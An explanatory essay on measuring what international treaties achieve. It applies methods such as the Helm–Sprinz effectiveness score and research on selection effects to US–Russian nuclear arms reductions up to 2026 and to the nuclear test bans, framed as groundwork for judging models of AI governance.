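# What nuclear arms control and the climate regime achieved, and what that shows about a model for governing AI

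## How to judge what a treaty achieved

Nuclear arms control and the United Nations climate regime are long-running efforts by states to limit a shared danger by agreement. In international relations, a regime is the set of treaties, bodies and shared rules that states use to manage one problem. The nuclear regime consists of the treaties by which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped their long-range weapons from 1972 onwards, several bans on nuclear test explosions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most of the world's countries promised not to acquire the bomb. The climate regime began with a framework convention in 1992. Governments then negotiated two agreements under it, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country write its own pledge. The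 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews the science for governments.

The results seen under a treaty count for or against it as a model for governing AI only to the extent that the treaty caused them. People who propose international rules for advanced AI often cite arms control as a model because the world has far fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986, or climate treaties as a warning because greenhouse gas emissions have risen since 1992. But warhead numbers might have fallen anyway once the Cold War ended, and emissions might have risen further without the treaties.

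### Compliance, effectiveness and the goal

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes several ideas that are combined in everyday talk about whether a treaty "works". Compliance means that a state does what the rule requires. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rule caused. Whether the underlying problem went away is a separate question.

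States can comply fully with a rule that has no effect. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After 1991, the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed and their factories discharged less waste. As a result, these countries complied perfectly with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out.

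A rule can also change behavior when people don't fully comply with it. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the standards of the American Clean Air Act, but Raustiala notes that the city's days above the federal ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. He adds that other factors may have helped. His other example is speed limits. Most drivers exceed them, but Montana's daytime limit still held some people back. When the state replaced it with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months.

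Attaining the goal is the most demanding standard and the hardest to trace to a treaty, because so many other things affect the outcome. Some scholars still insist on it. In *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, Kütting criticises research centred on regimes and looks for environmental rather than political benefit. Her criticism also applies to weapons treaties, since a treaty that halves two arsenals may have changed behaviour a great deal and still leave both countries able to destroy each other.

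### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, proposed a way to put a number on effectiveness. They place the actual outcome between two hypothetical ones: what would have happened with no regime, and the best result that all the countries could have reached by acting as one, with the costs of restraint taken into account. For something harmful, such as tonnes of pollution, the score is

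effectiveness = (no-regime outcome − actual outcome) ÷ (no-regime outcome − best collective outcome)

In a hypothetical case, a group of countries would have emitted 100 units of a pollutant without a regime. They actually emitted 90, and the best outcome for the group as a whole would have been 60. The regime cut emissions by 10 units out of a possible 40, so it scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the regime made no difference, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything cooperation could.

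Anyone can measure the 90, but the 100 is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the regime, so people who accept the same measurements can get very different scores. If a critic argues that a recession would have cut emissions to 95 anyway, the score drops to 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14. If the critic puts the no-regime figure at 90, the score drops to zero. If a defender argues that emissions would have reached 110, the score rises to 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40.

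Helm and Sprinz reject using the level of pollution just before a treaty in place of a guess at what would have happened without it, because countries might have cut their emissions anyway as public concern grew, technology improved or, in eastern Europe, economies collapsed. The treaty's own target is also a poor measure of the best possible outcome, because negotiators may choose one that their governments expect to meet without effort.

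The two researchers tried the method on two European agreements about acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent between 1980 and 1993, and the Sofia Protocol of 1988 required them to keep nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 at or below the 1987 level. To estimate the no-regime figure for sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed officials, environmental campaigners and academics, and the two researchers averaged the answers with those of one long-standing specialist. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's answers. They used a model to estimate the best collective outcome, in which each country cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home and abroad. With no regime, each country would count only the damage at home.

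Across all the countries studied, sulphur emissions fell by 49 percent. The experts thought they would have fallen by 41 percent without the regime, and the optimum in the model was a 62 percent cut, which gives a score of 0.39. The score for nitrogen oxides was 0.31. The protocol required a sulphur cut of 30 percent, well below what the experts expected without the regime, so checking compliance alone would have revealed very little about the regime's effect.

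These scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. If the experts' 41 percent was wrong by five points, the sulphur score would become 0.50 or 0.19, assuming the optimum stayed the same. The optimum would change too, because the model derives it from the same interviews. Yugoslavia gets the maximum score because the experts expected no cut there without the regime and sulphur emissions fell by 54 percent. But the country was breaking up in a war at the time, and few readers would credit the fall to a pollution treaty. Sprinz and Helm's *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes* proposed the same score for global problems such as climate change, where the no-regime figure is at least as open to argument. The score is useful mainly because it makes anyone who praises or condemns a treaty state their no-regime figure.

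### The selection effect

Comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out can overstate what the treaty achieved, because countries choose whether to join. Those already willing to do what it requires tend to sign, and they would have done some of it without the treaty. This problem is known as the selection effect.

The best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary current transactions such as imports. Acceptance is voluntary, and the IMF neither rewards it directly nor punishes refusal, so the article is a clean test of whether a legal promise alone binds a government. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories imposed restrictions in about 26 percent of the years observed and non-signatories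 in about 76 percent. The political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for economic differences between the two groups and reported in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She attributed the effect to reputation, arguing that a government that breaks a formal promise suffers for it in the markets.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, thought that most of this was selection. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the medicine, which makes it impossible to separate the drug's effect from the differences between those who take it and those who don't. The timing supported her, since among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature. The IMF's practice was to press members to lift their restrictions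 first, then urge them to sign.

Controlling for wealth or trade does not remove the problem if governments also differ in ways that no dataset records, such as a real commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict together, allowing the unmeasured causes of the two decisions to be correlated. By this estimate, the treaty made signatories 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had virtually no effect after that.

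Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. If breaking a promise harms a government, only governments that mean to keep it will make it, so a binding promise should produce selection. Some of the good behaviour before signature may even be an effect of the treaty, as governments prepare for an obligation they know is coming. Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without the correction for selection. The estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correction, so selection explained about four points of the fall from 27. Most of the fall came from other changes, above all the way the model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

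They then paired countries that signed with countries that had not signed but had looked similar in the preceding years. In the year after signature, the signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could plausibly be trivial or very large, and pairing can only match countries on measured traits. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) later reanalyzed the data, relaxing the statistical assumptions that Simmons and Hopkins had objected to, and found each side partly right. Among countries that signed, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 points, a smaller effect than Simmons had claimed but one that lasted about a decade. Among countries that did not sign, signing would have reduced it by 10.5 points, which suggests that the article did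 screen out the countries with more to change.

Capable researchers, working from largely the same records of over a hundred countries across three decades, have put the effect of one simple promise anywhere from 6 to 27 points. Nuclear arms reductions involve two main parties, and the climate treaties cover almost every country, so both leave hardly anyone to compare the members with. Estimates of what would have happened without those regimes have to come from historical evidence of what governments had planned, what they could afford, and when their behaviour changed.

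Even if a selection effect means that signing a treaty changes little, the institution around the treaty can still have a large effect. Von Stein thought that the IMF influenced its members both before and after they signed, by coaxing them to liberalise and by keeping unready ones from signing.

### Depth of cooperation

Selection also affects what treaties require. Governments write the rules they will later have to follow, and few will spend years negotiating a rule they expect to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) based their argument on this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They argued against a group of scholars they called the managerial school, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes.

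The managerial view starts from the finding that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has had little to do with it. Chayes and Chayes argued that when a state falls short, the cause is usually an ambiguous text, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic change beyond the government's control. So on this view sanctions are the wrong remedy, and they are also costly, only major powers can impose them alone, and they risk a long round of retaliation over a minor breach. Better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing will achieve more.

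Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply with treaties even when there is little enforcement, but they disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compared that conclusion to the reasoning of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Likewise, high compliance may mean only that a treaty has little "depth of cooperation", their term for how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

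They backed this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each would gain more by cheating while the other keeps it. The threat of retaliation, a return to high tariffs for some number of periods, deters cheating. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. With the numbers they chose, a 5 percent cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Those figures are illustrative, but deeper agreements need stronger threats wherever each side would profit from cheating.

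Their best evidence came from trade law. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. In the Uruguay Round, governments agreed to much deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization. They also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Some treaty breaches also looked deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to explain by unclear treaty text.

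Arms control fits the theory less neatly. Downs and colleagues described the early American–Soviet agreements as shallow, but they admitted that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 made deep cuts with no provision for punishing violations. They then questioned whether the cuts were really deep, because the Soviet state whose plans set the baseline no longer existed. They may well be right, but this shows how easily a theory can be protected from a case that doesn't fit by changing the baseline. They also conceded that their argument "fizzles" if situations in which each side gains by cheating are rarer than game theorists suppose, and that it is hard to measure how common those situations are.

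Good compliance with an undemanding agreement is poor evidence that the same arrangement would hold if it required something governments badly wanted to avoid. This does not amount to a general case for sanctions, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to copy a treaty.

### Design and problem structure

Even where an agreement did change behaviour, it may have done so because of its design or because of the structure of the problem. Design covers what negotiators can choose: the targets, who belongs, how inspectors verify conduct, the penalties for a breach, and who pays whom. Problem structure covers what they cannot choose, such as who gains from restraint, what states give up by it, how many states must agree, and how much outsiders can observe. Someone drafting rules for AI can copy another treaty's inspections or penalties, but not the circumstances that led states to accept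 them.

The acid-rain figures from Helm and Sprinz show how much the structure of a problem can make two countries' incentives differ, even before there is a treaty. Norway took in a great deal of foreign sulphur and sent little abroad. Experts estimated that it would have cut its emissions by 70 percent with no regime at all, which was also the collective optimum. They estimated that Britain would have cut by only 29 percent, against an optimum of 71, because much of the benefit would have gone to other countries. Britain stayed out of the sulphur protocol and cut by 35 percent. Researchers call a problem malign when states that follow their own interests end up far from what would be best for all of them. A regime has the most room to improve outcomes on such problems, but governments have the least incentive to let it do so.

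The effects of a treaty's design are hard to separate from those of the problem it addresses, because negotiators choose the design with the problem in mind. An easy problem may explain why a treaty is both strict and successful, and a lenient treaty with poor results may be the most that a hard problem allowed. The clearest comparisons follow one problem as the rules change, or look at similar rules applied to different problems. The two acid-rain protocols come close to this. The same forum produced both for much the same countries, and their scores were fairly close even though one required a 30 percent cut and the other a freeze. But the score for nitrogen oxides is based on one specialist's guesses, so the comparison is weak evidence. Because good pairs are scarce, larger statistical reviews, such as Breitmeier, Underdal and Young's *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*,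 pool many agreements.

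## American and Russian warhead reductions, 1972 to 2026

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Nearly all of the reduction came from the American and Russian arsenals. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, links the decline to a series of treaties.

Those treaties covered only some of the warheads in the world total. The total inventory is every intact warhead, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile excludes the retired ones, and deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile on missiles or at bomber bases. Negotiators concentrated on deployed strategic weapons, the long-range ones each country could use to strike the other's homeland. They mostly left out tactical weapons, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield, and no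 treaty required either country to dismantle any warheads.

### From ceilings to cuts

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to the first limits in May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, at about what each side had or was building. Satellites could count silos and submarines, so neither country had to admit inspectors. But the agreement set no limit on the warheads each missile could carry, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the Soviet SS-18 up to ten. By American estimates, the United States had roughly 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union 2,500. By 1990, each had more than 10,000.

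A second agreement, SALT II, followed in 1979. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never ratified the agreement, though both governments kept roughly to its limits until 1986.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went further in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each could remove and keep the warheads before destroying the missiles, so the treaty did little to reduce warhead numbers directly. But it let each country's inspectors into the other's missile bases for the first time.

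The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 (START I) was the first to require large cuts in strategic weapons. Each side had seven years from its entry into force to reduce to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles. Warheads were counted under agreed rules, and the total could differ a good deal from the real number. Every missile of a given type counted as a fixed number of warheads, so an SS-18 counted as ten however many it carried. An American bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as ten even if it could carry 20, and a bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one.

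Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location, and it reported changes in between. Inspectors visited bases to compare the list with what they found. They could check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, and they kept permanent posts outside factories that assembled mobile missiles. Both countries also shared the flight data from their missile tests.

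START I did not enter into force until 5 December 1994. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, leaving strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and Russia refused to let the treaty take effect until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the deadline in December 2001, the United States declared 5,949 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and Russia declared 5,518, both more than 40 percent below their 1990 figures.

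START II, which the two countries signed in 1993, would have cut deployed warheads further and abolished land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. They never carried it out, and Russia withdrew in 2002, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had by then signed the much shorter Moscow Treaty. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It had no counting rules or inspections of its own, so the two governments relied on those of START I until it ended in December 2009.

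### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*). The third limit was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly fill. The warhead limit was about 30 percent below the upper figure in the Moscow Treaty.

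For missiles, the negotiators replaced START I's fixed warhead numbers with the number of warheads actually on board. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were under covers that hid their design. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The negotiators specified the equipment inspectors could bring, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), based on interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with four people who had worked on nuclear policy in the US government. A joint commission met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

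Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead. *The Aftermath* (2026), an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers. These weapons have been in storage since 1992, so counting only those on the aircraft would have given zero, but hundreds of them are at the bomber bases and crews could load them within days or weeks.

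New START required little of Russia at first. In the first data exchange, in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,537, already below the limit of 1,550. Russia also had only 521 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, because it had retired old Soviet missiles faster than it could afford to replace them. For Russia, at least, this was the kind of shallow commitment that Downs and colleagues warned about. The warhead limit mattered more later, as Russia brought in new missiles. Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, and FAS reports that several types of Russian missile probably carry fewer warheads than they could because of the treaty.

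As a condition of supporting the treaty, senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for new delivery systems and refurbished warheads. The Obama administration responded with an estimate of about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway. According to Liang and Kimball, annual spending on the warhead programme has since risen to $20 billion, from an average of $8.5 billion in that plan.

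### The arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), an annual estimate for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the world's total inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and an estimated 4,012 of those were deployed. The United States and Russia owned almost 86 percent of the total inventory.

The total number of warheads is still falling, although stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, have started to grow. SIPRI's estimate of the total fell by 54 in the year to January 2025, to 12,241. Its estimate for stockpiles rose by about 130, but the number of retired warheads fell by about 185 as the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had withdrawn from service in earlier decades. Part of the rise in stockpiles comes from new information about Russia rather than new warheads,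 so a single year's change is weak evidence of a build-up.

The United States is also dismantling retired warheads more slowly than it used to. It dismantled an average of 1,077 a year from 1994 to 1998 and 175 a year from 2019 to 2023, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). In 2023 it dismantled 69, and about 2,000 were still waiting to be dismantled. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year, and the world total would then rise for the first time since the 1980s.

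China accounts for much of the expected growth. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from around 600 a year earlier. The Pentagon's estimate is similar, and nearly three times its figure for 2020. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, and it has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and President Emmanuel Macron has announced that France will enlarge its arsenal too.

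### What caused the fall

The best evidence on what caused the reductions is the U.S. Department of Energy's declassified record of the American stockpile at the end of each September. The record excludes retired warheads, so it shows when the government retired weapons rather than when it dismantled them.

| Period | US stockpile, start and end | Change | Treaties limiting US forces |
|---|---|---|---|
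| 1972–1989 | 26,516 to 22,217 | −16% | SALT, partly by informal observance; INF from 1988 |
| 1989–1994 | 22,217 to 10,979 | −51% | INF; START I signed in 1991 but not in force |
| 1994–2003 | 10,979 to 10,027 | −9% | START I; Moscow Treaty from June 2003 |
| 2003–2007 | 10,027 to 5,709 | −43% | START I and Moscow Treaty |
| 2007–2011 | 5,709 to 4,897 | −14% | START I to 2009; Moscow Treaty to 2011; then New START |
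| 2011–2023 | 4,897 to 3,748 | −23% | New START |

The American stockpile fell by 11,238 warheads between 1989 and 1994, before START I entered into force. That was 61 percent of the total decline from 1989 to 2023. In the treaty's first nine years in force, the stockpile shrank by only 952 warheads.

The largest one-year drop, 5,300 warheads, came in the 12 months to September 1992. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He promised to withdraw all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them along with those in the United States. He also promised that surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft would no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons in normal circumstances. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges on nuclear artillery, mines, short-range missiles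 and naval weapons. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and extended those pledges for Russia in January 1992.

Neither side signed anything, and the pledges included no inspections. NTI describes them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", politically but not legally binding, and estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest reductions to date. Susan Koch, who worked on arms control in Bush's National Security Council, similarly judged that the cuts went deeper and covered a wider range of weapons than any before (quoted in Young, 2016, *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*).

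The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives two reasons why Bush acted, neither of which involved a treaty: the break-up of the Eastern bloc and the fear that the Kremlin would lose control of its arsenal. The United States had kept thousands of nuclear shells and short-range missiles in Europe to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. These weapons lost their purpose when the alliance dissolved in July 1991. Bush hoped that giving them up would get Moscow to secure its own while the Soviet government was still able to. Negotiating over thousands of small weapons that satellites could not see would have taken years.

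Russia had less choice about many of its cuts, because it could not afford to maintain the arsenal it had inherited. The United States helped pay for them through a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored in 1991. The programme paid to destroy silos, submarines and bombers and to move warheads safely, and by its own count it helped to deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads. Under a separate 1993 deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

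The second steep fall in the table, from 2003 to 2007, also had little to do with treaty limits. George W. Bush had announced in November 2001 that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and saw no need for a treaty. Putin wanted one, and the Moscow Treaty made the announced range a legal limit. In 2004 the Bush administration decided to cut the whole stockpile by nearly half, which no treaty required. The selection effect applies to a treaty's limits as well as its membership, because here a government chose a limit that matched what it had already planned.

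The stockpile record, however, understates the effect of START I. The treaty limited deployed strategic warheads, and many of those the United States took off missiles went into reserve and stayed in the stockpile. The cut of more than 40 percent in declared warheads by 2001 is a fairer measure of what the treaty required. Some of the earlier fall may also have been in anticipation of START I, since Simmons and Hopkins argued that governments can prepare for an obligation they know is coming. Bush used his September speech to take 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, two months after he signed the treaty that was to eliminate them.

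The American funding is hard to separate from the treaty as well. START I set the deadlines and specified how each side had to destroy a launcher, and the Nunn–Lugar money paid Russian contractors to do it. Without START I, Russia would probably still have lost most of its old missiles to age and lack of money, but more slowly, and American inspectors would have seen much less of it. The no-regime outcome in Helm and Sprinz's score was itself falling steeply, and no one knows exactly how far it would have fallen.

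### Predictability and reversal

Defenders of the treaties can accept most of this and still argue that the treaties mattered because they made the cuts predictable and discouraged either side from reversing them. When START I's inspections had lapsed and New START was awaiting ratification, General Kevin Chilton, the commander of American strategic forces, told Congress that without the new treaty Russia's forces would be unconstrained and "we have no insight into what they're doing."

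Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that losing information can lead to more weapons. Intelligence analysts who can no longer check their figures replace a narrow estimate with a wide range. Commanders then plan for the upper end of that range and ask for more forces. According to FAS, both governments designed their current modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits.

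Each country could reverse part of its cuts. FAS estimates that the United States could increase the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though this would take years. It could realistically add another 400 to 500 on submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 or more at sea. If both countries loaded everything they could, including bombers, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, but FAS considers this highly unlikely.

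These figures show what the limits prevented only if either government would otherwise have loaded the extra warheads. For most of the treaty's life, there is little sign that the United States wanted to. It declared 1,420 warheads in September 2022, well under the limit. Cost and delay also constrain both countries. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate, while Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

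Tactical weapons provide a rough comparison, because the 1991 pledges covered many of them without inspections or a binding limit. The Arms Control Association cites estimates of 12,000 to nearly 21,700 Soviet tactical warheads in 1991, and puts Russia's total at about 1,850 in 2017. The head of US Strategic Command testified in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, 2,600 of them for strategic forces, which leaves about 2,000. The State Department reported the same month that it saw no sign of a large increase. So the Russian reductions have largely lasted more than three decades without a treaty.

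The unilateral pledges produced large cuts quickly, but because they lacked verification, they left the two governments without agreed numbers from which to negotiate further cuts. Russia released little to show what it had destroyed, and in 2005 the State Department complained that Moscow had not disclosed the status of several types of weapon it had promised to eliminate. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's superiority in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out.

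### The end of the limits

The INF Treaty collapsed first. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range. Russia denied this and made its own accusations. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads and has deployed it to Belarus.

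Inspections under New START stopped before the treaty's limits expired. The two governments agreed to suspend them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in return. Putin said that Russia would still observe the numerical limits.

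American intelligence could check that promise only from a distance. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department also had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. According to NTI, the department said in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit without inspections. Russia was clearly breaking the treaty's verification rules, but it seems to have stayed approximately within the treaty's limits.

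New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty limited American and Russian strategic weapons. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

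Neither country publishes treaty data any more, so there is no official count to show whether both have stayed within the old limits. The United States has taken one preparatory step. Congress provided $62 million to reopen the four missile tubes that the navy had closed on each ballistic missile submarine to comply with New START. Work is allowed from March 2026.

Talks had not resumed by the summer. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Moscow daily Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined dialogue under the current conditions and wanted a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reported that in October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent negotiations and said they would have to take account of the British and French arsenals.

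Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

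Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel. Kang (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. The United States has been moving away from such cuts. In his February speech, DiNanno named China's growing arsenal as one of two American priorities for arms control and said that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president ordered it.

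## The nuclear test bans

In his February 2026 speech, DiNanno also accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in 2020. The treaty that prohibits such tests opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, yet explosive testing has almost stopped. A 1963 treaty had already banned some kinds of test.

### The 1963 ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Open-air tests had scattered radioactive fallout across the world, and researchers were finding strontium-90 from it in milk and children's teeth. The three governments could not agree to ban underground tests as well, because nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a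 year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev offered no more than three. Explosions above ground were easy to detect from abroad, so a ban on those needed no inspectors.

Fallout soon declined. The United Nations estimates that the average person's yearly dose from it peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation, and fell by more than 90 percent by the end of the century. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but their explosions released far less fallout than the American and Soviet ones had.

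The number of tests hardly changed after 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union together averaged between 55 and 60 a year in the eight years before, and about the same in the eight years after. The earlier average includes both an informal pause of nearly three years and the busiest year, 1962, when the two countries carried out 175 tests. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotonnes, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990. Between those years, each country conducted about 300 underground tests, or nearly 20 a year, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by Philipp Rombach for a German foreign policy institute.

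The 1963 treaty therefore did much more for public health than for arms control. It barely constrained countries that could afford to drill deep shafts for underground tests, and the two newest nuclear powers, France and China, which were only starting to develop their weapons, did not join. Both later moved their tests underground without signing, so part of the drop in fallout might have happened without the treaty, though probably years later.

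### The 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) closed the gap by committing each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty sets no minimum yield, and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises understand it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. They may still conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

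Negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, and India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. But it takes effect only when all 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

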